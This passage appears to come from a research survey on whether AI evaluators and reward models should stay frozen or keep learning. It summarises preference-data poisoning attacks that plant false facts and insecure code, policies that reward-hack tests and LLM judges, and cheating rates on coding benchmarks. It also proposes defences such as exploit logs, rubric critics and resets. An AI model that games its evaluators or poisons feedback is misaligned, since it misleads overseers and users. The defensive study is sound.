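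The heart predictor also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing them. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues left most of the data unchanged and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. This works only while the other reward is strong enough, which seems not to have been the case at OpenAI.

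### Poisoned feedback

An outsider can also vote dishonestly to change a model, which corrupts the feedback for everyone. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user with no special access could cause lasting changes in a model that later trained on user votes. In simulations with 7-billion-parameter models, hundreds of malicious interactions were enough. The models learned to assert invented facts, write insecure code and repeat false financial news, with no noticeable loss of general ability.

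Preference training can change what a model states as fact, though developers had often assumed that it mainly affects tone and style. To test how large this effect could be, Hillel and colleagues also placed false examples directly in the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do. These made up 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check of abilities would have missed the damage.

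A popular chatbot collects far more votes than this, which should dilute one person's influence. But Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If so, a larger pool of votes offers less protection than it seems to. Hillel and colleagues simulated the training process and did not test a deployed service.

Estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment where poisoning 0.5% of the preference data gave a model a hidden harmful behaviour, and another where flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a reward model. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), tests on the PoisonBench benchmark showed that the effect grows with the logarithm of the poisoned share. Doubling the share from 1% to 2%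 would then add about as much harm as doubling it from 5% to 10%.

By contrast, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new preference pairs may need a great many of them. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the attackers have different powers and goals. Planting one narrow behaviour may take far less poisoned data than redirecting a whole policy, and an attacker who can choose which labels to falsify can do more with each one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that a preference label records only which of two answers is better, so its effect on the final policy is indirect and hard for an attacker to predict.

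*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that existing defences give limited protection, and shows mathematically that some known attacks could have the same effect with fewer false labels. A company could limit how many votes each account contributes, but an attacker could open more accounts, as with leaderboards.

### Testing a rubric change before accepting it

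An evaluator can also learn through its instructions while its weights stay frozen. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in HarnessRL, a system that revises an LLM judge's rubric during training. In an initial run with a fixed rubric, they compared the judge's scores for pairs of answers with a stronger model's preferences. The judge tied or failed to match the stronger model on 61.6% of pairs, including 19.8% where it preferred the wrong answer.

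HarnessRL divides each rubric revision among three roles. The first diagnoses why a criterion is failing, the second proposes a change, and the third, called the critic, decides whether to accept it. If a criterion seems to reward something superficial, such as a closing claim to have met every requirement, the critic regrades the same eight answers with the proposed rubric. It accepts the change only if the average score falls by 3.1 to 28 points out of 100. The lower limit screens out drops that could come from ordinary variation between gradings, and the upper limit blocks drastic changes. Any new or rewritten criterion must also distinguish between some of the eight answers.

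The critic checks for a fall in scores because a rise could just mean that the rubric became easier. If three attempts fail, the old rubric stays in place. HarnessRL also adjusts which tasks the policy practises and what hints it receives, and the critic checks those changes in other ways. The table shows the results for a policy with 4 billion parameters.

| | Score on held-out tasks | Score on other benchmarks | Pairs where judge and stronger model agreed |
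|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 57.8 | 43.9 | 38.4% |
| HarnessRL without the critic | 59.5 | 45.9 | 42.1% |
| HarnessRL | 64.5 | 49.8 | 48.9% |

The critic also made the rubric more stable. By the end of training, 14.1% of accepted rubric changes undid a recent change when the critic was absent, compared with 1.6% when it was present. The frozen judge graded the held-out tasks, but four of the five other benchmarks did not use it, so the improvement can't come only from learning to trick that judge.

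Most of HarnessRL's gain disappears without the critic, but the loss shown in the table is larger than the rubric check's contribution because the researchers removed all the critic's checks at once. In another test, when they replaced only the rubric component with an existing method that has no such check, scores fell by just 1.2 points on held-out tasks and 1.4 on the other benchmarks. The replacement differed in other ways too, so the missing check may not explain all of this smaller loss.

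With its checks, HarnessRL needed about 1.6 times as much computing per training step as the fixed rubric, and the critic accounted for half of the increase. It still reached its best result on the other benchmarks in less total time, after 250 steps compared with 475 for the fixed rubric.

The critic measures changes in scores, not in the quality of the judgments. A revision that penalises something useful can lower scores, while a good revision can fail the test because it affects too few answers. Human annotators reviewed 200 of the accepted rubric changes and concluded that 82.5% addressed the problem HarnessRL had diagnosed. The same Gemma model acts as judge, proposer and critic. Separating the roles stops a single call from approving its own proposal, but a blind spot in the model could affect all three.

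## When learning is worth the risk of corruption

Freezing an evaluator preserves its errors, and letting it learn can give it new ones. Both choices have reasonable arguments behind them, but each argument depends on premises that hold only for some evaluators.

### The two arguments

The argument for freezing has four premises:

1. The policy's outputs can alter the evaluator's state.
2. The evaluator judges worse in some of the altered states.
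3. Training or chance will lead the evaluator into one of those states.
4. The damage will persist.

The argument for learning has three:

1. Every evaluator makes errors.
2. Optimisation finds them.
3. Corrections are available from a source that is harder to corrupt than the evaluator.

All seven premises can be true at once, and then the choice depends on how large each effect is. But several are often false.

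Designers can largely prevent outputs from altering an evaluator by freezing the judge, giving it a fresh context each time and storing no notes. If a judge keeps state, some changes will make it worse. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from a method that adjusts the reward using numerical summaries of the prompt and the answer. The trained policy won 90.8% of comparisons on a chatbot benchmark when a frozen model produced the summaries, but 87.1% when the policy produced them itself, which made them shift during training. The shifting summaries added no information about the evaluator's mistakes, so the evaluator changed without learning anything useful.

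There is less evidence that training or chance will corrupt an evaluator. Training favours corruption when it rewards the policy for the more lenient scores that follow, as in the MONA experiments, but many training set-ups don't do this. Repeated retraining mostly failed to amplify a model's traits unless each round rewarded them again. Nobody seems to have measured how often a routine update makes an evaluator worse. How long the damage lasts depends on where it is stored.

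On the other side, every evaluator almost certainly makes errors. Even programs that test code do. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack the tests for 49 real software bugs. For 22.4% of the bugs, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%, so the number of errors found depends on which model attacks the tests.

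Optimisation often finds such errors, but newer models don't always exploit more of them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) looked for deliberate cheating among the coding tasks that models had passed. The share of passes that involved cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models ran under different conditions, and the newest ones passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, so the figures reflect these particular runs more than the models.

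Whether an evaluator should keep learning often depends on whether it has a good source of corrections. The source has to be more accurate than the evaluator on the items in dispute and harder for the policy to influence. An answer key meets both conditions, but a stronger LLM judge may meet neither if the same tricks work on it.

Rajan's work shows the risk of learning from a source that is no better than the evaluator. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of the new tests rejected the official fix. An LLM judge rated seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. An evaluator that learned from those tests would have become worse while its owners believed it was improving. Rajan then kept only tests that the official fix passed and the wrong fix failed, which produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training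 set.

### A break-even model

When all the premises hold, a simple model can compare the benefit of learning with its risk. The model is an illustration, not a result from the literature, and its numbers are invented. One round is an update to the evaluator and the training that follows it. Losses are shares of the quality the policy could have reached, so 0.04 means 4%.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
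|---|---|---|
| *a* | Loss per round from exploits that a frozen evaluator leaves unpatched | 0.04 |
| *b* | Loss per round that remains if the evaluator learns | 0.01 |
| *q* | Chance that one update corrupts the evaluator | 0.002 |
| *c* | Extra loss per round while the evaluator is corrupted | 0.3 |
| *D* | Rounds until someone repairs it | varies |

Learning saves *a* − *b* per round. If *qD* is well below 1, the evaluator spends roughly a fraction *qD* of all rounds in a corrupted state, and each of those rounds costs an extra *c*. Learning therefore wins roughly when

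*a* − *b* > *q* × *c* × *D*.

In the example, learning saves 0.03 per round. Each round of repair time reduces that saving by 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006, so the net saving is zero when the repair time *D* is 50 rounds.

The approximation slightly overstates the fraction of rounds an evaluator spends corrupted. The evaluator works properly for 1/*q* rounds on average and then stays corrupted for *D* rounds, so the exact fraction is *qD*/(1 + *qD*). The exact fraction, which the table uses, moves the break-even point to about 56 rounds.

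| Rounds until repair | Share of rounds with a corrupted evaluator | Net gain per round from learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0.027 |
| 50 | 9% | 0.003 |
| 100 | 17% | −0.020 |
| 200 | 29% | −0.056 |

Halving the chance of corruption per update, *q*, helps about as much as halving the repair time, *D*, but *D* is much easier to measure. A team would need about 1,500 updates in a row without corruption to show with 95% confidence that *q* is no higher than 0.002. It can estimate *D* by planting a known fault in a copy of the evaluator and measuring how long its monitoring takes to detect the fault.

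The loss from a frozen evaluator may also grow during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained policies to answer medical questions while an LLM judge checked each answer against a list of criteria (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credit early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A weak judge might therefore be worth freezing early in a run and updating later. Replacing it with a stronger frozen judge could also reduce the loss, without any judge having to learn during the run.

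The model leaves out three things that favour caution. One is correlated failure, where whatever corrupts the evaluator also disables the alarm. If the same users supply the training signal and the test results, a change in their standards will affect both, and the worst damage will take the longest to repair.

The model also leaves out irreversible harm, because it assumes that the extra loss stops once someone repairs the evaluator. But a policy trained on bad scores keeps what it has learned, and in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued from an overoptimised version never recovered. Harm to the policy's users may also be permanent.

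The last is undetected corruption. Suppose a team repairs 19 out of 20 corruptions within 10 rounds but doesn't notice the twentieth for 2,000 rounds. The average repair time is then about 110 rounds, nearly twice the break-even point.

### Learning from corrupted feedback

Research on bandit problems describes more formally how much corrupted feedback a learner can tolerate. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees a noisy reward only for the one it chose. For example, a team might choose among ten grading rubrics, trying one at a time and measuring how well it agrees with human labels. Regret here is how much less reward the learner earns than it would by always choosing the best option.

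*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) adds an attacker who can falsify some of the rewards. The attacker knows the learner's past choices and its current probability of choosing each option, but not which option it is about to choose. The amount of corruption, *C*, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker made to any option's reward in that round.

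Many ordinary algorithms discard an option once it looks clearly worse than the others. A few false results at the start can make them discard the best option permanently. Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running several copies of such an algorithm at different speeds. The slow copies receive only a small share of the rounds, and therefore of the corruption, and their decisions can override those of the fast copies.

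*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents a simpler method that loses much less. The algorithm works in increasingly long periods, and in each period it uses only the results from the one before. It never discards an option for good, so a poor-looking rubric still gets an occasional trial. However, an attacker who falsifies results in one period can make the next one longer, which wastes more trials on bad options. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes this weakness by fixing the length of each period in advance.

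The table shows how the part of the regret limit that depends on corruption has shrunk. *K* is the number of options and Δ is how much worse an option is than the best one. The example has ten options, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, and *C* = 100. The figures omit constants and logarithms, so they are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

| Algorithm | Regret due to corruption | Example |
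|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | *KC* × the sum of 1/Δ | 90,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | *KC* | 1,000 |
| Hu and Chen | *C* | 100 |

Little further improvement is possible, because Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm that performs close to the optimum on honest feedback can be made to lose an amount proportional to *C*.

These guarantees assume that each option's true quality stays the same and that the attacker can falsify results but cannot alter the algorithm or its records. They are useful only if *C* is small compared with the number of rounds. If a trick fools the labellers a fixed share of the time, *C* grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the average loss per round may not fall. The guarantees are therefore more useful against an occasional bad batch of labels than against a trick that keeps working.

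Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove a similar result for learning from several raters or reward models. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most *ω* over *N* comparisons. With *M* sources, the best achievable regret is on the order of

√(*N*/*M*) + *ω*.

More sources reduce the first term, which comes from random noise, but not the second term. With 10,000 comparisons and an *ω* of 200 (an average deviation of two percentage points), going from 4 sources to 100 lowers the total only from 250 to 210. A learner that treats the labels as unbiased can do much worse. In the paper's counterexample, its regret is on the order of the smaller of *ω*√*N* and *N*, which is 10,000 with these numbers, so the learner could lose something in every round.

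Corrupted labels matter even more for systems that must perform well in bad cases. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that aims to improve the average of its worst outcomes. When only the worst 10% count, the part of the paper's upper bound on regret due to corruption becomes ten times larger, while the part due to ordinary noise only about triples.

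### Resetting faster than an attacker spreads

The bandit results assume that the learner's memory is safe. Research on proactive security drops this assumption and relies on regular resets instead. In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) consider an attacker who moves through a network of computers. The attacker can control only a limited fraction of the machines at once, but may eventually infect all of them. They prove that the network can still compute correctly and keep its secrets if machines recover at least as fast as the attacker infects new ones.

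When a machine recovers, it reloads its program from read-only memory and gets new random numbers, so the attacker can't use what they saw earlier to predict its behaviour. Secrets need more protection, so the network splits each one into shares held by different machines. An attacker could still eventually copy every share, so the network regularly replaces the shares with new ones and has the machines erase the old ones, which makes any shares stolen earlier useless.

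Suppose 100 machines each run a judge, a majority vote decides the verdict, and an attacker takes over two machines a day. If each machine resets every 5 days, the attacker controls at most 10 at a time, but if resets happen every 30 days, the attacker can control 60 and decide every vote. The number of machines an attacker can hold depends on the rate of compromise multiplied by the time until a reset, just as the break-even model depends on *q* multiplied by *D*.

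The proof holds even if some infections are never detected and a machine stays infected forever, as long as the total number of infected machines remains below the limit. But it requires some hardware that the attacker can't touch, including the means of rebooting a machine. The machines must also exchange messages constantly, because the attacker can break the system's security if they stop for even a few rounds.

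The main difficulty in applying this to evaluators is that it requires a limit on how many fail at once. The same trick can work on every copy of a model, so regular resets work better for a group of different judges whose states may become corrupted at different times.

### Designs between freezing and continuous learning

Four designs let an evaluator learn while limiting when it changes and what it learns from. Each moves the lasting state somewhere else.

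| Design | Where the lasting state is | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the evaluator within a run and update it between runs | The label pool and the next version's weights | Labellers and developers; the policy, through the outputs they see |
| Keep versions that can be restored | The archive and the record of which versions were sound | Anyone who can edit the archive or choose a version; the policy, if its outputs affect the tests that guide that choice |
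| Verify exploits before learning from them | Reference solutions, tests and recorded exploits | Whoever writes the references; the policy, if an LLM's opinion replaces a direct check |
| Keep an exploit log and start each judge fresh | The log | The process that writes the entries; the policy, through the outputs that process reads |

**Updating between runs.** A gap between runs gives developers time to test a new evaluator before a policy trains against it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned during training to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the LLM judge and made it accept failed attempts. In later experiments, the developers added a check on the style of the messages, and the exploit stopped. They also test the evaluator by altering correct actions in ways known to either preserve or break their correctness.

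An evaluator update works best when it uses outputs from the current policy. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) compared two ways of continuing to train an evaluator that writes grading criteria. Training on the current policy's answers brought larger gains, while training on the original policy's answers could make the evaluator worse. The current policy then improved on all four benchmarks when it trained with the updated evaluator. The labels for the current policy's answers still have to come from a source the policy can't easily influence.

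Keeping old versions makes repair faster. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the model's instructions as a stopgap on the night before the rollback, and restoring the previous version then took about 24 hours. OpenAI was restoring a policy, but the same approach works for an evaluator if the team has saved the evaluator's prompt, rubric, notes and weights. The team should also save the policy from the same point so that it can restore both.

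A suspected exploit may turn out to be good work. When Rajan's attacking model could not see the official fix, 31% of the supposed exploits that passed the tests were the official fix itself. An evaluator that learned to reject them would have penalised correct answers. In code, running both versions can settle whether a suspected exploit is real, and Rajan recommends doing so wherever possible.

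The repair also needs checking. Luo and colleagues make the smallest change that blocks an exploit, replay the recorded attempt to confirm that it now fails, and check that honest solutions still pass. They then let agents try the task again and audit any new passes. This last step matters because a patch can stop the recorded exploit while a slightly different one still reaches the hidden answer. After their final patches, no agent reached the hidden information and every new pass was legitimate, though they tested this on only three cases. Language models do the audits, so the policy could still mislead them with what it writes.

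**Keeping a separate exploit log.** A judge that starts each session fresh can still benefit from past cases if a separate process records known exploits and gives every session the same list. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains with evolving rubrics because fixed ones don't adapt as a policy tries new behaviour. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the method keeps adding negative rules that describe the hacks it detects during training.

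Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, manage a list of this kind more carefully. Their system improves the prompts, tools and memory around an AI agent without changing the agent's weights. It looks for patterns in failed attempts and turns them into criteria. A judge then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable, without seeing whether the attempt succeeded. New criteria start on probation and become active only if they help explain failures. When a problem disappears, its criterion becomes dormant, but the system can reactivate it if the problem returns. As in the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, temporarily poor evidence does not permanently remove an option.

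The system uses the criteria only to suggest what to fix. It accepts a change only if the change raises the average score on separate validation tasks by more than a set margin, which keeps a bad criterion from redefining success. On tasks not used in this process, the method scored 53.7 with one model and 38.0 with another, compared with 49.2 and 32.7 for the best alternative. However, the same language model runs the agent and every stage of the improvement process, so its blind spots could affect all of them.

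A policy could corrupt an exploit log without permission to edit it. If most of the essays that cheat also cite sources, a careless entry might lead future judges to distrust citations. Entries should therefore describe a specific trick, include an example, and pass a test on honest work. Ostrovsky and Yung's network has a similar division of memory, because each machine erases its own past while the network as a whole preserves what it needs. Its machines also exchange messages only in a special form that can't carry a virus. A judge reading an entry in plain prose, however, might follow instructions hidden in a quoted example.

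### A maths grader with checkable answers

Learning is easiest to justify when an answer key exists, because the corrections are then accurate and up to date. The policy can't change the key, and a team can use it to label thousands of the policy's newest answers with almost no effort.

The key also makes repair fast. Suppose the team tests each new version of the grader on 2,000 answers with known labels. If the grader is 90% accurate, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a drop of three points will probably show up at once. With *D* = 1 and the other numbers from the example, learning is worth the risk even if one update in ten corrupts the grader. The team could freeze the grader during each run, update it between runs and restore the previous version whenever accuracy falls. If a program can compare the answers directly, the team may not need a learned grader for them.

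An answer key does not show whether the reasoning was sound, and a proof may have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for proofs, starting with scores from human experts. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing flaws, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the grader's reports, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

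As the policy's proofs became harder to grade, the researchers used more computing power to label them. The grader analysed each proof several times, and the second model checked the reported flaws. If enough of the most critical reports held up, the proof received the score they gave it. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

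But this source of corrections is weaker than an answer key. If every analysis misses the same flaw, a bad proof enters the training data labelled as good. From the second round on, the grader also started from a model that combined the previous round's grading and proof-writing abilities, so what the policy had learned could carry over into the grader. Experts should keep labelling a random sample of proofs, including ones that every automatic check has accepted.

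### A judge of essay quality

Essays have no answer key, and a more detailed rubric does not fully replace one. A better judge can apply a rubric more reliably, but it can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in medicine and science, where answers are also open-ended. Even when the training judge was strong, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy had improved mainly at including what the rubric listed, and its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

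The rubric may therefore need to change as new problems appear. *EvoRS* (2026) updates its reward system using the policy's own outputs. In writing tasks, signs of reward hacking became more common under a fixed rubric and under another method that updates its rubric. They stayed lower under EvoRS and fell further after it changed the reward system. The process that redesigned the rewards had no information about which signs the researchers were counting, so it could not have targeted them directly. The other updating method's failure shows that changing an evaluator frequently is not enough.

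A team can check some corrections to an essay judge without agreeing on what makes a good essay. For example, it can take an essay, add a sentence claiming that the author has checked every fact, and have the judge grade both versions. The added sentence doesn't make the essay better, so any increase in the score is an error. Repeating this with many essays gives reliable labels for that one trick. The team can then add a rule to the exploit log and confirm that the judge grades honest essays as before.

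Broader changes to the judge are riskier. It might learn, for example, that readers now prefer shorter paragraphs. Those readers may have good reasons, or they may have got used to the policy's style. For such changes, the judge should stay frozen during each run and learn between runs from people who have read little of the policy's work. Those people should compare essays without knowing who or what wrote them. Anchor essays would show how much the new judge has changed, but the team would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement.

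### Human raters of persuasive advice

The case for learning is weakest when people rate advice by how convincing they find it. Suppose a chatbot recommends that users leave a steady job to start a business. A persuasive answer can earn a high rating by changing what the rater believes about the risk. Since the rater also supplies the corrections, the chatbot can influence those too.

The lab can freeze a reward model trained on such ratings, but it can't freeze or restore the raters. OpenAI replaced a sycophantic model within days, but that did not undo any decisions users had already made on its advice. Hiring more raters won't help much if the advice sways most of them in the same direction.

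The lab can still collect corrections on narrower questions. One group could check the advice's factual claims, presented as a plain list, without reading the persuasive version. Another could record whether the advice mentions the main risks. These judgments depend more on outside evidence and less on how convincing the writing is. The lab could use them to update the reward model between runs and leave out ratings of how convincing the advice was.

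Following up with users would better show whether the advice helped, but a new business may take years to succeed or fail. By then, the lab may have trained several newer policies on the original ratings. Until that evidence arrives, the lab should keep the reward model's overall standard fixed and limit how much of the chatbot's advice each rater reads.
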